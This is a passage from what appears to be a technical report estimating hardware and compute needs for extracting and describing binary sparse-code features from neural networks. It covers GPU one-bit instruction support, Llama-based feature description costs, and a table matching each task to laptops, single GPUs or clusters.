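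The feature is awkward to use even on Ampere. Ampere's largest one-bit instruction compares 16 codewords with 8 others, 256 bits at a time. According to a reply in *Ampere 16x8x256 BMMA*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this instruction appears in the documentation of PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, but not in the C++ interface that most programmers use. In a later thread, *Implement all supported matrix shapes for wmma::bmma_sync*, an NVIDIA representative says the company now regards the C++ interface as a fallback and recommends newer interfaces for the best performance, wgmma on Hopper and tcgen05 on Blackwell. The customer who had asked for the feature replies that one-bit operations are slow on newer hardware and that tcgen05 doesn't support them.

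An independent analysis of NVIDIA's compiler is consistent with this. *Tensor Core Intrinsics* lists a dedicated one-bit instruction for Ampere and none for Blackwell. *Intrinsic Table Architecture (607 Registered Entries)* lists one-bit XOR routines for Hopper, but the listing doesn't show how fast they are.

| GPUs | One-bit matrix operations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere | Supported by a dedicated instruction | NVIDIA's documentation, forum replies and the compiler analysis |
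| NVIDIA Hopper | Accepted, speed unclear | NVIDIA's minimum requirement and the compiler analysis |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Probably accepted, but apparently not in the newest interface | NVIDIA's minimum requirement, a customer's statement and the compiler analysis |
| AMD | Not supported in the rocWMMA library | AMD's documentation |

AMD's *rocWMMA precision support* lists 8-bit integers as the smallest integer type, and types it doesn't list are unsupported. On GPUs limited to these types, one can store the signs as 8-bit numbers and use ordinary matrix multiplication.

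A GPU can also compare packed bits without its matrix units. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* still lists an instruction for counting bits and one for combining words bit by bit. One-bit matrix support isn't worth paying extra for in this work, because even comparing all pairs takes only minutes without it.

### Describing the features

Writing and testing descriptions of the features can take more computing than extracting them. Quirke and colleagues used 40 passages to write each description and 100 to test it. At 256 tokens per passage, that comes to about 61,000 tokens per feature if the language model reads the test passages twice, once for detection and once for fuzzing. The 400 features they sampled per coder would then take about 25 million tokens, and a full set of 8,192 features would take about 500 million.

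The features were described with Llama 3.1, which comes in several sizes. Describing all 8,192 features would take about 6 hours on the data-centre GPU with the 8-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter version would take about 49 GPU-hours and need at least two such GPUs for its memory. Training the code with the covariance penalty takes less than an hour of arithmetic at 200 passes. Since description takes much longer than training, it is sensible to describe a sample of the features first.

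### What the researchers report

| Work | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Göring and colleagues | Four H100 GPUs | About 400 GPU-hours for the whole project, including failed runs |
| Yu and colleagues | H100 GPUs for vector quantisation and K-means | 9 and 7 minutes for 500,000 vectors |
| Cho and colleagues | Not named in the experiment details | Not given there |
| Quirke and colleagues | Not named in the description of training | Not given there |
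| *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* | Not named in the abstract | "Minutes versus hours" for Quant-CAM and Score-CAM |

The 400 GPU-hours are a poor estimate of the compute needed for sign codes, because Göring and colleagues had to train the hundreds of classifiers they studied. Comparing 10,000 test images with 50,000 training images by the signs of 1,024 neurons takes about 5 seconds on the laptop, even with ordinary arithmetic.

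Cho and colleagues tested only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, citing "computational limits". A model with 8 billion parameters typically has hidden states twice as wide as those of Llama 3.2-1B. With a code four times as wide as the hidden state, each vector would need four times as much computation as in the 1B model. Their 200 passes over 6.6 million vectors would then take about 2.2 hours of arithmetic on one data-centre GPU, including the penalty. Extracting a codebook from a single layer of such a model therefore seems feasible, though comparing many layers and methods would multiply the time needed.

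### Matching tasks to hardware

The table gives the smallest practical machine for each task. It leaves out exact factorisation because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, so better hardware helps little.

| Task | Machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read and compare the sign codes of a small image classifier | Laptop CPU | None in practice |
| Search 10 million packed codewords, or count how often features occur together | Laptop CPU | Bandwidth for single queries, arithmetic for counting pairs |
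| Assign 10 million stored vectors to 400 codebook entries | Laptop CPU | Arithmetic |
| Collect 10 million hidden states from a model with 1 billion parameters | One consumer GPU | Arithmetic |
| Train an 8,192-bit autoencoder for 200 passes over those states | One consumer GPU | Arithmetic, and bandwidth with small batches |
| Train a 65,536-bit autoencoder with the full covariance matrix | One data-centre GPU | Memory capacity |
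| Train binary sparse coders on 10 billion tokens from a model with 1.7 billion parameters | One data-centre GPU, for a day or more | Arithmetic |
| Extract codes from a model with 70 billion parameters, or use one to describe thousands of features | Cluster with at least two data-centre GPUs | Memory capacity |
| Repeat the extraction for hundreds of networks, layers or random seeds | Cluster | Arithmetic |
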